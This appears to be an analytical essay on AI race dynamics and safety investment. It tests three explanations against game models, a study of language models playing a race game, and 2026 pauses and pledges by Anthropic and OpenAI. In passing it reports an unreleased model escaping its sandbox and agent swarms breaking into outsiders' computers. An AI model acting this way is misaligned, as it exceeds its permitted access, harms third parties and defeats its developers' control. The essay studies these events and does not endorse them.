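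Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how often people would have rushed without one. It also kept the expected length of the race constant, and no third party could be harmed. Someone who risks losing £2 may enjoy the gamble in a way that the head of an AI company would not. The study is reasonable evidence that people respond to their rivals more than to a change in their own risk, at least when the stakes are small.

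### Language models in the same race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Companies increasingly use language models to advise on decisions or act on their behalf, so the models' behaviour in a race may come to matter in its own right.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
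|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

All the players faced the same payoffs, so the structure of the race did not determine how often they rushed. They also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 rushed on almost every turn when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%, which is close to what a player maximizing only its own expected earnings would do. Over the same range, Gemini 3 Flash went from rushing on 100% of turns to 54%, while GPT-5-nano rushed on 12% to 15% of turns at every level of risk.

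Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two smallest OpenAI models. In Han's model, adding rivals increases rushing. GPT-5-nano's rate of rushing rose from 16% to 27%, then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payments and lengthened the instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

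Language models may not understand the game well. The researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the table. Qwen's choices also changed when neutral letters replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", although the game was the same.

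Instructions also strongly affected how the models played. In the models the researchers tested this way, describing the company's executive as highly risk-tolerant rather than highly risk-averse raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that used such a model to plan its strategy might therefore get advice that reflects the attitude to risk it had written into the prompt. The comparison with humans rests on only ten races per model at each level of risk, and the researchers call all their findings exploratory.

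### When private loss still restrains a firm

Competition has least effect on safety measures that cost money but take little time. A company can hire security staff, or run automatic monitors on its own agents, without falling behind its rivals. Leaders who expect to suffer from an attack in 2028 have a stronger reason to pay for these measures than leaders who expect one later, and their rivals' behaviour gives them little reason not to. A rival that spent the same few billion dollars on computing power instead would gain only a small lead, because the industry spends hundreds of billions.

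When safety requires delay, competition can push a company to neglect it regardless of how far ahead its leaders look. They might all expect a disaster within their tenure and still release a system early, because the rewards of winning would also come within that time. Making them more patient would not help, and could even make them keener to win if the rewards lasted for decades.

Companies are more likely to accept a delay if they have a large lead. In Armstrong's model, a team whose lead is at least as large as its enmity can be completely safe, because no rival would gain by overtaking it. A company also loses little by pausing when the danger is mostly to itself, since a system that attacks its developer's own computers isn't much use in a race. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in 2026 show that a leading company will sometimes slow down, although OpenAI was able to move most of the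 computing power to other work.

For a company without a large lead, the most promising change may be to make losing less painful. Bova and colleagues examine a "windfall clause", an idea from Cullen O'Keefe and others, under which companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit from transformative AI. Suppose the two teams from earlier, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, each promise to donate half the prize. If they regard the donation as only a fifth as bad as a disaster, because it goes to causes they mostly support, the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%.

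Both teams gain. The winner gives away half the prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because it is much more likely to survive and collect the other half. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.47. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain the most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead.

The agreement takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal would block it. The companies would also have to believe that the winner would keep its promise when it might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

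## What AI companies did in 2026 as the dangers came closer

In 2026 Hassabis shortened his timeline by several years, and Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to do enormous damage within a year. Anthropic and OpenAI held back models, paused training and called on the industry to slow down. The companies' decisions are a rough test of the rival explanations for underinvestment in safety, because each predicts a different response to nearer dangers.

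### Three predictions

If short-termism kept safety effort low, effort should have risen as the dangers came closer. It should have risen even at a company acting alone, because the horizon mismatch argument is based on the company's own losses, not on what its rivals do.

If externalities caused the underinvestment, companies should respond to closer dangers mainly by preventing harm to themselves. A company would guard its models against theft, which could hand years of expensive work to a competitor, and it would act quickly after an accident that might bring lawsuits. It would do much less to prevent harm to strangers that nobody could trace back to it.

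If race dynamics were the cause of underinvestment in safety, we would expect companies to ask everyone to slow down together, but not to slow down alone for long. They might still spend money on safety even if their rivals didn't, because they would lose little ground by doing so.

The same act can fit all three predictions. A company that pauses for two weeks after its AI agents break into someone else's computers may fear a disaster, fear a lawsuit, or believe it can pause that long without losing the race. We would learn more from a long, expensive delay that didn't follow an accident. We learn least from public support for a joint slowdown, because a company can ask for one without expecting to get it.

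### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In older versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that promise on 24 February 2026, according to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

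The new policy sets two conditions for a pause, according to another newsletter, Memorandum: Anthropic must be leading the field, and there must be a material risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that a pause by a careful company would only change who led the race.

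Kaplan's reason is almost exactly the race explanation. The first condition also matches the race models, in which a team with a large lead can take precautions without losing the race. If short-termism were the explanation, Anthropic should have strengthened its promise rather than weakened it, because Amodei had written only a month earlier that powerful AI might be one to two years away.

A company may also cite competition when it has other reasons. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, at a valuation of $380 billion, and investors might have disliked a policy that could force it to stop work. But they could have disliked it because rivals would have carried on, so the wish to satisfy investors is hard to separate from concern about competition.

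Anthropic's handling of its next major model, Mythos, doesn't fit Kaplan's argument so well. Anthropic slowed down alone for four months at about the same time as it dropped a promise to do so. It had called Mythos too dangerous for the public, and it held the model back from February to June. Amodei wrote on X in October that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches.

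Holding back a release is less drastic than stopping training, since the company can keep using the model in its own research. The cost estimate is also Amodei's own. Even so, four months is a long time to withhold a product when the leading companies are only a few months apart.

In June, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. The company argued that the world should keep the option of slowing down, but said it would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The post called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

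### OpenAI's pauses after its incidents

OpenAI slowed down in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused training on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reported that the company cited security and alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend). Axios reported that OpenAI stopped one kind of training, which prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks.

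OpenAI acted alone, but the pause probably set it back less than its length suggests, because it was able to move most of the computing power to other work. It was also short of computers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, heavy use of the Astra model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI could therefore use computers taken off training to serve more customers, if the hardware suited both jobs.

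Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, again after security failures by its own agents. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

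Both pauses fit the externality prediction, because OpenAI acted when its own systems had failed and it could expect to be blamed. The people whose computers its agents entered were outsiders, but the harm was easy to trace, so OpenAI had to worry about lawsuits and angry politicians as well as the victims. The pauses are weak evidence for or against short-termism, because an accident can convince a company that a danger is more likely or more serious than it thought, which would give it reason to act even if its timeline stayed the same.

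### Calls for a joint slowdown

At a staff meeting in early September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though Siddiqui's account, based on a Bloomberg report, suggests that agreement would be difficult. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up. The essay links to an open letter with the same aim, *Pacing the Frontier*.

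Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which depends on anyone's investment horizon. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents, which alarmed him.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
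2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second requires other companies to agree, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. This is probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products.

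The race explanation predicts that companies would divide the steps this way. Letting evaluators in doesn't slow a company down much, but it makes a joint slowdown easier to agree on. In the two-firm game discussed earlier, a firm facing a fairly large loss should be careful only if it trusts its rival to be careful too, and outside evaluators give it a reason for that trust.

Altman said that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also expressed support.

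These replies required little of the companies, and the joint slowdown soon looked unlikely. By Alberto's account, President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Once governments had refused, a company could keep asking for a slowdown with little risk of having to carry one out.

A leading company may also want everyone to slow down for reasons unrelated to safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead at the time and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, which gives Anthropic a motive to support a slowdown. OpenAI may have the same motive, since Alberto sees the two as dominating the frontier. This motive doesn't explain why smaller rivals such as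 Musk's company would agree.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. Amodei later wrote that it recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Because the companies acted jointly and the accord imposes no delay, companies racing as hard as they could would have had little reason to refuse.

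The evaluators have had a limited effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings in November. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Competition therefore hinders even the checks that would make it safer to stop competing. *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

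### Anthropic delays its next model

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, as saying that the company would admit the evaluators but would not slow frontier development on its own, and that the other measures had to apply across the industry. But Anthropic also disclosed, among the risk factors, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft.

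Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei (2026) presented the delay to the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after the company listed. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purposes were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and to improve its alignment.

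Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. This makes the delay better evidence of a company acting before an incident than OpenAI's pauses are. It is also the clearest case of Anthropic taking a step alone that its policy no longer required.

The externality explanation accounts for part of it. If thieves copied the weights, Anthropic would lose much of what it had spent on the model, so it has a commercial reason to secure them regardless of the effect on others. Better alignment does more to protect the public, but it also has commercial value because a model that disobeys its developer is a poor product. Investors read that the delay was meant to prevent theft, while the public read that it was also meant to improve alignment. Anthropic may have had both aims from the start and told each audience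 about the one that audience cared about most.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and it introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work can begin at once. Without the wait, each new model could start improving its successor as soon as it was finished, before people had time to study it.

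The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which he calls an experiment and says may get longer. But if safety requires 60 days, the most natural reason for stopping at 14 is that rivals aren't waiting at all.

He still thinks a complete pause in AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop it first and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed that. On listing day he had gone further than the February policy, saying that Anthropic would pace its training and releases for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the company would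 "not bend to either business or political pressure".

That pledge doesn't depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic kept it while rivals pulled ahead, that would be strong evidence against the race explanation. Nobody can check this yet, and Anthropic's directors have considerable freedom to decide what the public benefit requires. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that the real test would come when that benefit became costly.

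OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. The statement, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants shared standards so that progress can continue without putting more careful developers "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*).

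OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture some of the gains from letting a model reason at length. Outsiders can't check the company's published figures because they come from its private computer code. OpenAI proposed no way to enforce the limits, whereas Amodei asked for a law.

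Google released models throughout this period, even though Hassabis had shortened his own timeline and said he supported pacing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases don't show that Google was neglecting safety, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still release it quickly. But Anthropic had good reason to think that rivals would use any time it gave them.

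### What a six-week delay costs

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

Faster AI progress makes the danger seem nearer, but it also means that a delay of the same length gives up more progress. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. At twice the old pace, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have before.

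We can put a rough upper limit on the lost sales. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. If revenue kept growing at that rate and the delay pushed all future growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. At the third quarter's level of sales, that is roughly $2.7 billion a quarter.

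The true cost is probably much smaller. Customers keep finding new uses for existing models, and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments. Amodei says these will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. Anthropic also kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

People outside the company also cannot confirm how long the delay was. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider had seen the original November date or will see the training begin. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

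We can't tell from the share price how costly investors thought the delay was. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, but the company was joining a widely used share index that day, so index funds had to buy. Investors had also been able to read in the prospectus about a delay of more than a month, so the price should already have reflected much of the bad news.

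In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is only about a ninth of a year. That fits the race prediction that companies will avoid slowing down for long on their own, though it shows that they will accept a short delay.

### Staff and spending

A lasting rise in safety effort should show up in budgets and staff numbers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Each transfer adds to safety work and also takes someone away from making the models more powerful.

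We can't establish a trend in safety spending from these numbers. We would also need to know how many people did safety work before, how fast the rest of the company was growing, and whether the moves are permanent. For example, if Anthropic went from a hypothetical 200 safety staff out of 4,000 to 300 out of 8,000, more people would work on safety but it would get a smaller share of the company's effort. Amodei wrote in September that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about risks, but that phrase is too vague to compare with later years.

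With the extra staff, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay. It now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make them harder to steal, and is gradually replacing other companies' software components with its own. Most of these measures should start to work quickly, and they also protect Anthropic's own property.

A company with a short horizon should favour quick fixes as the dangers come closer, as in the earlier model, and a company that ignores harm to outsiders should favour measures that protect itself. But a company that cared only about the public good might also start by securing its model weights, because a stolen model could do great harm.

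### The record scored against the predictions

The table counts an act as "for" an explanation if the explanation predicted the act, and "against" if the explanation predicted the opposite. "Unclear" covers acts that could count as either and acts about which the explanation makes no prediction.

| Act in 2026 | Alone? | Short-termism | Externality | Race dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February) | Yes | Against | Unclear | For |
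| Anthropic holds back Mythos (February to June) | Yes | For | Unclear | Against |
| Anthropic says it would pause if rivals did (June) | No | Unclear | Unclear | For |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks (August) | Yes | Unclear | For | For |
| OpenAI pauses training again, for an unknown period (September) | Yes | Unclear | For | Unclear |
| Amodei calls for a joint slowdown, and rivals agree (September) | No | Unclear | Unclear | For |
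| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit evaluators (September) | Each alone | For | Unclear | For |
| Six companies sign the White House accord (September) | No | Unclear | Unclear | For |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks (disclosed October) | Yes | For | Partly for | Partly against |
| Anthropic pledges to take as long as necessary (November) | Yes | For, if kept | Unclear | Against, if kept |
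| Anthropic waits 14 days and asks for a law requiring 60 to 90 (November) | Partly | Partly for | Unclear | For |
| OpenAI asks for shared standards (November) | No | Unclear | Unclear | For |

Race dynamics match the most rows, but many of those matches are statements, promises or steps that slow nobody down. Anthropic's two expensive delays fit less well, because each time the company gave up some of its lead without waiting for rivals to do the same. But both delays were temporary, and Anthropic was telling the public, investors or both at the time that lasting restraint had to be shared. Nearly the whole record fits a revised race explanation, in which companies slow down alone for weeks or months but not for years.

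Short-termism explains the same two delays best and the February policy worst. It explains the delays only if Anthropic's leaders had started to care about harms they earlier thought too distant to matter. But the dates Amodei gave in January were already well within the planning horizon of a founder who runs his own company, so his timeline can't explain much of the change between then and November.

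Externality is hard to score because the same measure often protects both the company and the public. An accident caused by a developer's own agents harms strangers, but it also brings the developer bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. The best test would be whether companies acted on harms that do them little damage, such as the gradual effects of persuasive AI. None of the acts in the table was mainly about such a harm. This only weakly supports the externality explanation, since companies may have dealt with the most urgent dangers first.

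In his second essay, Amodei asks for rules that would reduce the externality but not eliminate it. He wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with a new safety law. He doesn't ask for strict liability, so other people could still bear much of the loss from a careful company's accident.

### What else changed in 2026

Expected dates for AGI changed in 2026, but companies also learned from incidents how their own systems behaved. Someone who learned in August that a swarm of agents could attack unrelated targets would have reason to be more careful even if she still expected AGI in 2045.

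Safety researchers also had better models to study. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. If that is right, even companies that have always been patient should do more safety research now than in 2023, because each month of it achieves more. Short-termist companies would also do more as the danger came within their planning horizon.

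Anthropic was preparing to go public for most of this period. On 1 June, three days before its report on slowing down, it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that the company's warnings have repeatedly appeared close to product launches or fundraising, though it acknowledges that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. Amodei's second essay came after the listing had raised the money, but a good reputation still benefits a company whose staff will be selling shares for months.

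Yet in its prospectus, Mowshowitz argues, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much as possible like a normal company. A company trying to sell shares on its safety record would have emphasized that record there. If he is right, Anthropic's managers thought investors would see restraint as a cost. They may have expected a warmer response from customers, recruits and lawmakers, who were more likely to read the essays.

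Amodei says that being careful helps Anthropic hire. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This would let a company profit from safety work that mostly benefits other people, and give rivals a reason to copy it. He calls this a race to the top and says it works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead as well as to be careful. The evidence so far is his own experience of recruiting.

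Public pressure also grew. OpenAI discussed a pause after resignations and public warnings by former researchers, according to Siddiqui. On the day Anthropic went public, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI, Hindustan Times reported. Amodei's pledge that day may have reflected a change of mind, but it was also a response to the protesters. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to the journalist Moran.

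New laws were becoming more likely too. Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were building. A company that expects regulation can gain by adopting mild rules early and helping to write the permanent ones. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the report, Anthropic said it would change the language on state rules. Amodei's November essay favours a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

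The founders also had less money at stake than their shareholdings suggest. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If a delay cut the value of a founder's $20 billion stake by 1%, she would personally lose $40 million, and the other $160 million would have gone to charity. An ordinary shareholder with the same stake would bear the full $200 million loss. The delay would therefore cost the founder less, though the difference matters less if she cares about the charities.

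These changes make it impossible to say how much effect a closer date had by itself. Anthropic's decision in January will be easier to interpret in one respect, because the listing will be over and the money raised. If it extends the delay while its rivals keep releasing models, the race explanation will look weaker than it does after six weeks. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it finished the safety work or felt it could wait no longer, since Anthropic alone decides what counts as good enough.
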